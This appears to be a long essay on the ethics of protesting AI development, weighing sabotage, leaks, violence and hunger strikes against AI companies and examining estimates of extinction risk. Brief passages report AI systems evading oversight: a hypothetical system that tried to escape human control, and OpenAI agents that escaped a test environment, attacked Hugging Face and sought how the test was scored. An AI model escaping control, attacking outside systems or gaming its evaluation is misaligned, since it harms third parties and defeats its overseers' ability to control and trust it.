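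Malm's main opponents are the people he calls strategic pacifists. He told Bookforum that they think violence always backfires on a movement, even if they don't necessarily think it is always wrong, and that nearly all of them include property damage in this claim. In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, he responds with the examples of Black communities in the American South that protected non-violent marchers with guns, and the African National Congress (ANC), which turned to sabotage after peaceful protest against apartheid had met with massacre. Nelson Mandela regarded non-violence as a tactic to drop when it stopped working, and Malm wants climate activists to see it the same way. Researchers dispute whether radical wings help movements in the way he believes.

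ArtReview notes that Malm distinguishes property destruction from violence against people. A pipeline can't suffer and has no moral standing, so breaking one is wrong only if it wrongs somebody. On this reasoning, the owner's financial loss matters little compared with the deaths climate change will cause. Malm also thinks terrorism would be catastrophic for the climate movement because it would discredit everyone in it.

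His claim that moderate tactics have run their course is much weaker for AI. Climate campaigners had marched and lobbied for decades before he wrote, while campaigners against AI have had only a few years. His claim about property is also less permissive than it first sounds. If damage matters only because of its effects on people, a saboteur has to know who depends on what she breaks. Poisoning a village well, for example, is an attack on the villagers even though the well itself has no moral standing.

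### Leaking a company's secrets

Arguments for covert lawbreaking apply better to AI when no property is damaged. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company has hidden test results in which its new system tried to escape human control, and she secretly and illegally gives them to a newspaper. Voters then learn something they need to know to decide how much risk to accept, and the embarrassment falls on the company that misled them. She doesn't have to be right that AI will kill everyone, because readers can judge the documents for themselves.

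Lai defends leaks of government secrets in much this way. Delmas is more cautious. She told NUPR that she considers government whistleblowing a kind of "political vigilantism", because one person overrides everyone else's rules about secrecy and may endanger national security. She thinks it can still be justified, but that it needs its own justification. The engineer would have to limit what she released, because publishing the system or the techniques for building it would spread the danger she was trying to expose. She should also report the results to a regulator first if that has a real chance of working.

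### Data centres and pipelines

A protester might try to extend Malm's argument to the data centres where companies train AI, since a computer has no more moral standing than a pipeline and the protester thinks it threatens more lives. But many data centres serve a large number of customers. The building where a company trains an AI system may also store a hospital's records and a payroll firm's accounts, and a failure there could delay an operation or leave a family without wages. Damaging a pipeline can also harm bystanders, since a rupture can ruin farmland and a shutdown can leave houses cold, but an outsider knows even less about what depends on a company's computers.

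This counts against sabotage by Lai's own standard. He thinks uncivil protest can be fairer than a roadblock when its burdens fall on the culpable. A saboteur who disabled shared computers would burden people as indiscriminately as protesters who occupy a runway. The ten people sitting at the AI company's door would be more selective about whom they inconvenienced.

She would also be taking risks on behalf of people who never asked her to. A review of Delmas's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises this problem about resistance in general. Oppressed people have a special authority to decide when to fight, but there is more room for doubt when somebody else starts the fight for them and they suffer the consequences. An AI saboteur would claim to be defending the patient whose operation she had delayed, but the patient might disagree.

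Sabotage would probably also achieve less against AI than against environmentally destructive businesses. Lai notes that environmental saboteurs often hope to make such a business too expensive to continue. That might work against a mine that barely makes a profit, but the leading AI companies expect such large rewards that they would probably hire more guards and move the work to other computers.

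Even successful sabotage of one AI company might not make anyone safer, a problem that climate activists mostly don't have. Emissions add up, so keeping a barrel of oil in the ground makes warming very slightly smaller, provided nobody pumps another to replace it. But by the protesters' own account, a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, and if a Californian company loses six months, a Chinese or British one may build it first. A defender could say that the delay buys time for an international ban, but it wouldn't buy much unless it affected every serious developer, and a secret attack might make a ban harder to negotiate. American officials might suspect China of damaging an American data centre. They might also move AI research into secret military sites, where outside experts couldn't check whether it was safe.

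### Anonymity and the courtroom

A covert protester doesn't have to explain herself in court, but Lai thinks this matters less than people suppose. On his view, the public needs to know what she did in order to judge it, but doesn't need her name, and she can hear the criticism while staying anonymous.

This works for the statues in Taiwan, because everyone understood what paint on a dictator's face meant. A broken computer has no obvious message, and people could blame a criminal, a foreign spy or bad wiring. If the saboteur published a statement, nobody could question her about it. Wynd Kaufmyn had to defend her reasons for blockading OpenAI to a prosecutor and a jury. An anonymous saboteur avoids that questioning, and if she hurts someone by accident, the victim has nobody to sue. The police may also wrongly suspect lawful campaigners.

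Juries sometimes acquit people accused of property damage. On 25 November 2026 a London jury acquitted five climate activists, including a teacher and a cancer biologist, of conspiring to commit criminal damage, according to Extinction Rebellion's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy* (2026). The charge arose from a protest during a heatwave four years earlier, when protesters broke windows and glued posters to walls at the headquarters of Rupert Murdoch's British newspapers, which they accused of misleading people about the climate.

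This account comes from the defendants' own movement. AI campaigners shouldn't treat the verdict as permission to break windows. The charge was conspiracy, and the teacher said prosecutors had no evidence of one. The jurors may have agreed with her while disapproving of the damage, or they may have sympathised with the cause. The case also shows a drawback of acting openly, since she had waited four and a half years for the trial.

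### Damage to things and harm to people

People often use the word "violence" for both smashing a window and breaking someone's jaw. Lai warns against sliding between these meanings, and the two acts need to be judged separately. A protester can pay to replace a window, but nobody can compensate a dead security guard. The guard also has a right not to be attacked, however good the attacker's cause. So a person can defend breaking an office window without defending assault, and critics can condemn it while accepting that assault is worse.

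In practice, damaging property can still endanger people. An arsonist can't be sure that a building is empty, and firefighters may have to go inside either way. An attack on someone's house also threatens anyone inside. Malm's distinction between things and people is therefore hard to apply to arson or to any attack on a home.

If sabotage is justified because marches failed and the stakes are enormous, someone can use the same argument for violence against people once sabotage has failed. Malm quotes Mandela's account of the ANC's plan, which ordered saboteurs to avoid any loss of life but allowed for guerrilla warfare and terrorism if sabotage didn't produce results. Mandela faced a regime that denied most South Africans the vote, so his decision may be defensible. But his example shows that a movement can forbid killing at one stage while planning for it at a later one.

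Delmas's limit is harder to discard than Malm's warning about terrorism, because it rests on what we owe to people. Malm's warning depends on how the public would react, and a desperate activist may persuade herself that the public will eventually approve.

AI protesters also can't rely on proportionality to keep them from escalating to violence. In an ordinary dispute, delaying a building project obviously doesn't justify wounding a guard. But when someone weighs an injury against the survival of humanity, no injury looks excessive. Anyone who believes in a serious risk of extinction therefore needs a rule against harming people that doesn't weaken as the stakes rise.

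### Does near-certain doom justify violence?

Some commenters on internet forums argue that if extinction is almost certain, anything that prevents or slows it is worth doing, including violence, and that people who predict extinction are avoiding this conclusion. At least one of them says he isn't calling for violence and only finds it inconsistent that people who fear extinction won't discuss violence. Others argue that since the protesters reject violence, they can't really believe what they say.

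The argument rests on a confusion between how likely a disaster is and how much an act would change that likelihood. Suppose the chance of extinction is 99 per cent. With eight billion people alive, an attack that lowered it to 98.9 per cent would save eight million lives on average, while one that raised it to 99.1 per cent would cause eight million more deaths. High stakes increase the harm of a mistake as much as the benefit of a success, so they give nobody a reason to attack until she knows which her attack would be.

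There are good reasons to expect violence to backfire. It would make people who warn about AI look dangerous, and politicians who might have voted for a pause would avoid being associated with them. Companies would share less with outsiders, citing security. They would also replace anyone who was hurt and continue the work.

Even well-informed campaigners misjudge such effects. One forum reply argues that environmentalists who opposed nuclear power made global warming worse. Nobody ever acts with certainty, as the usual response points out, so we have to go by the odds. But uncertainty is also a reason to prefer acts we can put right. If the AI turns out to be harmless, a protester can apologise for an hour's sit-in and pay her fine, but she can't make up for a killing.

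Militants who murdered abortion doctors reasoned the same way and felt just as certain that they were preventing mass killing. A firm rule against violence is most useful when someone has found a convincing argument for breaking it. A critic could object that keeping the rule would be absurd if it meant letting everyone die, and few philosophers would forbid a violent act known for certain to be the only way to save humanity. But nobody in the dispute over AI knows this about any act, and someone who thinks she does is far more likely to be mistaken than right.

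The charge of insincerity fails too. A lung specialist who knows that smoking kills millions of people every year campaigns lawfully for higher taxes and advertising bans, and nobody concludes that she secretly thinks cigarettes are safe.

Demanding strict laws does not commit anyone to private violence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing has persuaded many people that superintelligence would kill everyone, wants an international ban that governments would enforce with military force if necessary, but he rejects violence by individuals. These positions are consistent, just as a person can want the police to stop drunk drivers without wanting neighbours to shoot at them. Under a treaty, people know the rules in advance, the rules apply to everyone, and governments are answerable for what they do.

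### Attacks, and how the groups responded

Some people have used violence anyway. In April 2026, a petrol bomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive and shots fired into an Indianapolis politician's house both endangered people, even if the attackers thought they were only damaging property. Five months later, vandals broke windows at Mila in Montreal. They did less harm but chose an odd target, since the institute's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause human extinction.

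PauseAI's ban on lawbreaking covers all of these acts, and Stop AI's commitment to non-violence covers at least the first two. Stop AI enforced that commitment by expelling Sam Kirchner, and when he later disappeared, one of its members warned the police about him.

That warning was easier to give because Stop AI works in the open. Its members use their own names and expect to deal with the police, so one of them could report a colleague without exposing a secret. If a member of a covert cell gave up on non-violence, the others would have to choose between protecting strangers and protecting themselves.

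## Hunger strikes against AI companies

Hunger strikers avoid most of what makes sabotage hard to defend. They damage nothing, give their names, endanger only themselves and, on a public pavement, usually break no law. At least four people have gone on hunger strike against AI companies since September 2025, and by early December 2026 no company had met any of their demands.

### The strikes

Guido Reichstadter, whose group Stop AI is known for its blockades of OpenAI, stopped eating on 31 August 2025 and began a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters the next day. In 2022 he had gone on hunger strike for two weeks outside a Florida mayor's office to draw attention to climate change, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026). This time he called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately and help repair the harm.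 He also delivered a letter asking the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Anthropic didn't respond. Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days and accused "corrupt and inept governments" of protecting the companies in his closing statement.

Michaël Trazzi began a strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices a few days after Reichstadter began his, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter. He wanted DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to stop. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) reports that Trazzi fainted after about a week and ended his strike on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet stopped after 16 days. DeepMind didn't respond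 either.

Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates from outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. His main demand is that the company stop recursive self-improvement. He listed eight conditions and said he would end the strike if any one were met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Anthropic could meet two of them by itself. It could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or halt its AI work and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty between two countries. Governments could meet two others by ratifying a treaty that halts AI development or by using executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement in the United States.

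Callender's other four conditions for ending his strike don't require concessions from anyone. He would stop if his health fell below limits he had set, if he found a better use for his time, if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, or if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours. A second protester joined him for a planned four-day fast. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) describes several others sitting with him on Thanksgiving at a table laid with empty plates. Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day.

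### How a hunger strike works

Suppose a tenant has asked her landlord for months to repair the heating, and she stops eating on the steps of his office. He may not want to watch her suffer. Her neighbours may also blame him, even though she could eat whenever she liked, because he could end the strike by calling a plumber. Her hunger is also evidence that she means what she says, since few people go hungry over a complaint they don't believe, so a passer-by might decide to find out about the heating.

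The pressure a hunger striker puts on a company depends on how far its executives think the striker will go. If the striker announces that he will stop before he harms himself, they can wait. Critics of the AI strikes raised this problem. One forum commenter asked why executives would change course for a striker who had said from the start that he didn't intend to die. Another replied that the suffering would draw attention to the arguments, even if it didn't change the labs' policies by itself.

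The health limits on Callender's strike make it safer but weaken it as a threat, though it can still work as an appeal to the public. As an appeal, it resembles communicative disobedience, except that he breaks no law. It succeeds if people who notice him then examine the case against recursive self-improvement.

He said that having to continue for 40 days or more would be "bad press for Anthropic", according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. That is a plan to damage the company's reputation until it gives in. But he also said he would leave if he thought of a better use for his time, so he isn't using the threat of his death to pressure anyone.

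### What a striker takes from others

A hunger strike does not block anyone's way, whereas a blockade can cost a cleaner her wages and delay people who have nothing to do with AI. It also passes the test of whether protesters would accept the same tactic from their opponents. If cancer patients fasted outside the office of a regulator who was drafting a moratorium on AI, Callender could hardly object, and the regulator could keep working.

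Candice Delmas has defended a right to hunger strike, mainly for prisoners. A free adult's right to refuse food is in one way easier to establish, because nobody has custody of him or a duty to feed him. But people can have a right to do something unwise, so the right to hunger strike doesn't show that a particular strike is a good idea.

A hunger strike also burdens people other than the striker. His family may be frightened, and the company's receptionist has to walk past him every morning. In April 2016 a group fasted outside a San Francisco police station to demand that the mayor dismiss the police chief. KQED (2016) reported that one of them fainted on the second day and that an ambulance later came to check on the strikers. These burdens are small compared with those of a long blockade, but they grow as the striker weakens.

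### Is it blackmail?

Critics of hunger strikes compare them to a man telling his partner that he will kill himself if she leaves him. His threat puts pressure on her but has no bearing on whether she should stay. They argue that whether Anthropic should stop its research depends on how dangerous the research is, and a protester's failing health is not evidence of that. If executives gave in to save his life, they would be making a decision that affects millions of people for an irrelevant reason.

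A defender of hunger strikes can reply that most protest gives its target a reason to change that isn't evidence the target's policy is wrong. A company that changes its policy because of a boycott, for example, is responding to lost sales. But a boycott's pressure grows with the number of people who support it, which gives it some democratic value. A person with no supporters can go on hunger strike, and the pressure depends on how much the public would mind the striker's death.

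Mohandas Gandhi, who fasted many times for political and religious reasons, worried that fasting could be coercive. He held that a person may fast to reform someone who loves him, but not to extract a concession from an opponent. In 1918 he fasted in Ahmedabad to hold striking mill workers to their pledge not to give in. The mill owners, some of whom were his friends, settled within days. Gandhi later admitted that his fast had put unfair pressure on them.

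Gandhi didn't always keep to his limits on fasting. In 1932 he fasted in prison against a British plan to give India's lowest castes, then called untouchables, separate electorates. B. R. Ambedkar, their most prominent leader, supported the plan but gave it up because he would have been blamed for Gandhi's death, and he later condemned the fast. Because the country revered Gandhi, his fast could force a less powerful man to give up something his own people needed.

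The AI strikes look doubtful by Gandhi's standard. Amodei and Callender are strangers, and Callender hopes that bad publicity will move the company. Reichstadter's appeal to Anthropic's employees fits a little better, since some people in AI companies already share his fear, and a fast might move them to act on it. But an unknown 22-year-old has almost none of the power that made Gandhi's fasts coercive. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can ignore him, so the charge of blackmail would fit his strike only if it were more effective.

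### What the strikers asked for

Whether the charge of blackmail is fair also depends on what the striker demands. If the tenant on the steps is fasting until her landlord repairs her heating, he can easily end her fast by doing something he already owes her. But he can't end a fast that she means to continue until the city abolishes rent, and her neighbours would be unfair to hold him responsible for her hunger.

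Reichstadter's demand lies between these. Anthropic could stop its own work, but it would give up its whole business, and according to the protesters its rivals would carry on. Two of Callender's conditions are like the abolition of rent, because only governments can ratify a treaty or use executive powers. The company can lobby for these measures, but it would not be at fault for Callender's death if Congress refused.

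Anthropic could add Callender's proposed warning to its products without stopping any research. Its prospectus already warns investors that AI could end humanity, so a protester can reasonably ask why customers don't get a warning too. Callender wants the text to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all benefit from gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, and to describe the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic might still object to the wording. It could believe the danger is real and still consider "AI might kill everyone" a misleading label for a program that drafts emails.

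Trazzi asked DeepMind to promise to stop if other companies did too. This seems to demand even less of DeepMind, which would never have to do anything if the others refused. Mikhail Samin, who fears AI as much as the strikers do but opposed their strikes, criticized the demand for this reason. He thought the other companies were extremely unlikely to agree unless the American government told them to, so it would be better to ask DeepMind to call for government action. Another commenter thought the demand was clever because DeepMind could accept it while giving up almost nothing, and campaigners would gain a public admission that the race ought to stop if everyone could stop together.

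A smaller demand can be more coercive, however. A strike for a warning label puts more effective pressure on Anthropic than a strike for a treaty, because the company can't deliver a treaty but can easily add a label, and may do so just to end the strike. The label demand is still easier to justify, since the company loses little by giving in and arguably owes its users the information anyway, while the treaty demand blames the company for more than it controls.

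Callender avoids some of this unfairness by accepting any one of his eight conditions, so Anthropic only has to meet the easiest. But if Anthropic printed the warning to end his protest, customers would learn little about what the company believes. A promise from Hassabis would also be more informative if he made it freely, although breaking it would embarrass him either way.

### Prisoners and free citizens

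The best-known hunger strikers have been prisoners, which makes the AI strikes unusual. In the winter of 2025–26, eight activists from the British group Palestine Action refused food in prison while awaiting trial on charges such as breaking into an arms company's site and damaging military aircraft. The last of them, Umer Khalid, ended his strike after 17 days without food and three without water, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Imminent Death, Final Palestine Action Prisoner Ends Hunger Strike in UK*. The prison's governor had agreed to meet him. After the meeting, the prison gave him post and clothes it had withheld and lifted restrictions on his visitors.

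Khalid couldn't march or lobby, and he had few other ways to be heard. The governor controlled the conditions he was complaining about, and the prison was responsible for his welfare because it had locked him up. Anthropic hasn't confined Callender, so it doesn't have the same responsibility for him, and he has other ways to protest. He had demonstrated against both Anthropic and OpenAI in earlier months. Gazetteer SF's *Faced with global extinction, anti-AI protestors ask Anthropic to ‘please stop’* (2026) describes a rally that other campaigners held at the same building four days before he began his hunger strike.

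Callender could answer that he had tried marching and the company had carried on. People who are free to protest can still lack power over a decision that may kill them. In 2016, San Francisco's mayor told hunger strikers that they had a right to protest but that he wouldn't dismiss the police chief. The chief resigned the following month, but only after a police officer had shot and killed another person, so the strike may not have caused the resignation.

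Still, a prisoner has worse alternatives than a free person, and this bears on whether a hunger strike is worth the danger. Reichstadter himself went back to other methods. In March 2026 he joined nearly 200 people who rallied outside Anthropic and then marched to OpenAI and xAI, Futurism reported. Trazzi helped organise that protest, which involved far more people than the strikes had and didn't require either man to risk his health.

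### Samin and the strikers

Samin told the strikers that he admired their courage and wished they hadn't started. He thought a hunger strike could be powerful if the public already saw the demand as just, and if the target would either give in or look villainous for refusing. He argued that these strikes failed that test. Onlookers would learn that somebody was very frightened of AI, when they needed to learn that scientists were worried and why. He expected the strikers to make their views look more marginal.

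His other objection was about the value of the strikers' lives. One commenter replied that he would die to reduce the risk of extinction by a small percentage, and called the maths trivial. It does look trivial. With eight billion people alive, someone who ran a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying would break even if he lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 800 billion. (The one in a hundred is invented for the example. The real danger varies from person to person and rises the longer a strike lasts.)

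But nobody can tell whether a hunger strike lowers the risk by so little or raises it. The calculation also leaves out what the striker could have done instead. If he would otherwise campaign for another 40 years, a one-in-a-hundred chance of death means the cause loses nearly five months of his campaigning on average, and he will also get little done while he is weak. The strike has to do more good than he would have done in that time, which is a much harder test than lowering the risk by one in 800 billion. Samin said that he too would give his life for a small chance of preventing the disaster, but he thought most people who believe they face that choice are mistaken. He thought a movement should assume so, especially when others who share its aims disagree with the person about to take the risk.

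Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter's strike, not his own. He had asked for something DeepMind could say, he didn't feel powerless, and journalists were already interviewing him. He was watching his health, there were medics nearby, and he thought the strikes had been relatively safe so far. He fainted within days, which doesn't prove his judgement unreasonable but supports Samin's suspicion that people misjudge the danger once they are committed.

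They also disagreed over whether a hunger strike casts its target as a villain. Trazzi said he had never described Hassabis that way. Samin answered that a hunger strike is the wrong tool for anyone who doesn't want the public to see the target as a villain. Another commenter asked whether any protest avoids this, since it is hard to accuse someone of risking human extinction without making him sound villainous. The reply was that a striker also makes the target answer for the striker's own suffering. This seems right. A marcher who calls DeepMind's research reckless accuses the company of something it does, but if Trazzi had been seriously hurt, people would have blamed Hassabis for an injury that Trazzi had chosen to risk.

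Trazzi later made a 22-minute documentary in response to Samin. His post about it, *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, cites coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News and support from DeepMind employees. So Samin was probably too pessimistic about how much attention the strike would get. There is less evidence about whether it persuaded anyone. Samin had already noted that some DeepMind employees were at least as worried as the strikers and still worked there, so their sympathy might not change anything. Hassabis didn't make the promise. The strike may have helped Trazzi recruit people for the larger marches of 2026, but those marches had other causes too, including a year of alarming news about AI.

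### Imitation

Trazzi began his hunger strike because Reichstadter had begun one, and Sheremet flew from Amsterdam to join Trazzi. According to someone who spoke to Trazzi beforehand, getting others to join was much of his plan. A striker who recruits others puts them at risk as well as himself. If Trazzi had stopped after a week and somebody he inspired had carried on until she was permanently injured, he would bear some responsibility for her injury, even though she was an adult who made her own choice.

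Recruiting people to a hunger strike is more troubling than recruiting them to a march because of who might join. Some people who read about a hunger strike have an eating disorder or are already thinking about suicide, and preventing human extinction could seem to them a noble reason to starve. One of Samin's supporters wanted a firm rule against sacrificing one's life largely because of such people. Anyone who expects everyone to die soon may also care less about protecting their own future.

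These worries apply more to publicising a fast as heroic than to fasting itself. A striker who tells admirers to support him by writing to their representatives has partly addressed the problem. Callender's table of empty plates was a gentler invitation, since missing one dinner is harmless for most people, but it still made refusing food the way to show support.

### Duties towards a striker

A company doesn't have to meet a hunger striker's demands, but someone going hungry outside its offices has a modest claim to a reply. The mayor of San Francisco plainly refused the 2016 strikers, so they knew his answer when deciding whether to continue. Anthropic and DeepMind gave the 2025 strikers no clear answer, and Anthropic didn't immediately respond when Davis asked about Callender's protest. Whether a private company owes the public an explanation of its research is a larger question.

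Executives may fear that meeting a hunger striker would reward the tactic and bring more strikers. That is a good reason for Anthropic to offer the organisers of lawful marches the same meeting, so that nobody has to fast to get one. The company should also make sure that its security guards take strikers seriously and know to call an ambulance if one collapses.

Organisers and fellow strikers have heavier duties, because the striker listens to them. They should make it easy to stop. When Trazzi ended his strike, he announced that the movement would continue, and his allies had good reason to be relieved rather than to treat his fainting as a failure. Friends should never count on a striker to reach a particular day, and they shouldn't act as his doctors. The San Francisco Standard reported that Reichstadter coached Sheremet on his diet over a video call in September 2025. He meant it kindly,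 but an independent doctor with no stake in the strike's success is a much better source of advice.

Journalists affect the danger too. Headlines that count the days turn a protest into an endurance contest and make it harder to quit. Reporters can explain the demand and the evidence behind it, and give the end of a strike as much space as the beginning. They should be careful with a striker's claims about how long he can last. Khalid, who has muscular dystrophy, said that after 17 days the hospital gave him a choice between treatment and likely death within 24 hours.

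The hospital left that choice to him. Doctors generally have to respect a refusal of treatment from an adult who understands what he is refusing, even if he will die, and a bystander has even less right to force a stranger to eat. It would be wrong to assume that he has lost his reason because he thinks AI might kill everyone, since many scientists take that possibility seriously. Anyone who passes him can ask how he is, disagree with him, or say they hope he will eat, but they shouldn't encourage him to continue for another week.

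Starvation can cloud a striker's judgement, though, and if he is surrounded by admirers he may find it hard to say that he wants to stop. A doctor should therefore speak to him alone, early on, about what he would want if he became confused. If he collapses or no longer makes sense, and nobody knows of a clear and considered refusal, the people around him should call for emergency help. Wrongly calling for help is a less serious mistake than wrongly letting him die, because he can resume his protest afterwards.

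## What a protester must know before breaking the law over a disputed risk

Unlike a hunger striker, who mostly hurts himself if he is wrong about AI, a protester who wrongly blocks a door hurts other people. They lose the same time and wages however sincerely he believed in the danger.

Suppose a passenger smells smoke on a train and wonders whether to pull the emergency cord. If she pulls it and the smell comes from a burnt sandwich, she will delay six hundred people and may throw a standing passenger to the floor. If she waits until she sees flames, people may die. Nobody expects her to be certain, but she ought to spend a few seconds looking for the source of the smoke.

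Governments have a similar problem with AI, which the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls an "evidence dilemma". They may impose useless rules if they act early on thin evidence, or act too late if they wait for strong evidence. Protesters have less information than governments and no authority over the people they inconvenience.

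### Four beliefs behind a blockade

The passenger has to be right that there is a fire, that it is likely to spread before the next station, that it is on her train and not in a field outside, and that stopping will help. She could easily overlook the last condition, but a burning train in a tunnel is usually safer if it keeps going until it leaves the tunnel.

Someone who blockades an AI company needs to believe that the danger is real, that it is near, that the company adds to it, and that the blockade will reduce it. Evidence for one of these beliefs is often not evidence for another. If she is 70 per cent sure of each, assuming the ones before it are true, she should be only 24 per cent sure that all four are true. That might be enough to justify an act that places almost no burden on others, but it is a poor basis for one that burdens them heavily.

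Protesters usually defend only the claim that the danger is real. When Stop AI announced its blockades in 2024, it argued at length that extinction was nearly certain. One reader complained that the group hadn't explained why disruption would help. An organiser agreed and said he didn't have time to write a proper explanation.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, defends more of the argument. At the November rally he said that Anthropic was one of the few organisations that might achieve recursive self-improvement by 2027, according to International Business Times UK. If he is right, the danger is near and the company adds to it. According to the same report, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. But Coxon wanted Anthropic to lobby governments and work with its rivals for a ban, and that is not a reason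 to block its entrance.

### How likely, and how soon?

The most cited estimate of the danger comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest survey, which it ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

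Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, explains how AI Impacts got these numbers. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. About half of those who answered a question on extinction or disempowerment put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and about a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) shows that respondents to the 2023 survey disagreed widely, with answers ranging from 0 to 100 per cent.

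Quoting the 10 per cent as the chance that AI kills everyone misreports the survey, because the question also covered a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. The question also set no deadline. Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted didn't reply, and those who did may be more or less worried than the rest. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

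Some well-informed people make the stronger claim. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) reports that he thinks the risk from current systems is low and that his figure applies if future ones lack proper safeguards. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate". He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes both remarks, along with Bengio's view that the world is "playing Russian roulette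 with humanity", which doesn't include a probability.

Estimates of the existential risk from AI depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the median guest chose a range of 40 to 60 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who already worry about the risk are more likely to attend such an event. A forecasting tournament held some years ago put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, interviewed current and former employees of the leading companies, and one of them put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

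Polls that sound similar may also measure different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. Their definition of a catastrophe included a financial loss above $100 billion, which is far from extinction. Only 3 per cent of 4,260 researchers surveyed in 2024 named the threat to human existence as their greatest worry, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can think extinction has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about current fraud.

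Kauk asked 241 chatbots and similar systems the AI Impacts question, and their estimates of the risk were also about 10 per cent. A protester shouldn't count this as support, because the systems learned from text that includes the published polls and are probably reproducing the researchers' answers.

The evidence on timing is weaker. Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey thought there was an even chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The questions are nearly the same, so the 56-year gap suggests that the researchers had no settled view. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about whether a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 30 per cent found this very plausible and another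 33 per cent somewhat plausible (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). The sample is small, and "somewhat plausible" is a weak endorsement.

In its February 2026 report, Bengio's panel gave no probability of extinction. It judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities they would need to escape human control, but not enough of them to do so. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, and some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

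The Hugging Face attack strengthened the case that companies can lose control of their systems. It gave much less support to the claim that this will end in extinction, since the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that showing how AI could do severe harm doesn't show that the harm would be permanent, so a protester also has to explain why people couldn't recover.

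### Are the numbers worth anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They describe three ways to arrive at a probability. An insurer can count past car crashes, an astronomer can work out the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics, and anyone can make a judgement and express it as a number. AI has never caused an extinction, and no tested theory predicts when it would, so only judgement is left. Forecasters with excellent records on elections and inflation haven't shown that they can predict something unprecedented.

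They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can assess, and that a number reflecting someone's hunch isn't such a reason. This duty seems to apply even more strongly to protesters, because nobody elected them. A caterer who loses a day's pay to a blockade can fairly ask for a better reason than an average of guesses.

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in the peer-reviewed article *AI and the falling sky* that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they lead the discussion of AI's dangers, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already happening. They too stress that no actuarial statistics exist for the risk of extinction, a point they take from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more alarmed than they are.

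Many academics share the sceptics' caution. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay about a meeting on AI safety, attributes this caution partly to the "AI winters", when the field had a reputation for overpromising. But it adds that AI can already do so much that less speculation is needed, and that researchers struggle to name a task AI won't manage soon.

The sceptics have shown that protesters shouldn't say "10 per cent" as if someone had measured it, but they haven't shown that the risk is small, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it is zero. A factory isn't entitled to put a new chemical in the water just because nobody can estimate the chance that it causes cancer. A protester would do better to describe how companies could lose control of their systems and why that might be permanent, since listeners can examine an explanation more easily than a percentage.

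### Stop AI's 99 per cent

Stop AI's claim that extinction is more than 99 per cent likely starts from the plausible point that no experiment can show a system will stay safe before it exists, and that the world is too complicated for a mathematical proof. The organiser who published the announcement admitted that going from there to near-certain extinction was "a reasoning leap". He had argued that failures would eventually be fatal, and to fill the gap he added the claim that such a system's parts need conditions that kill humans.

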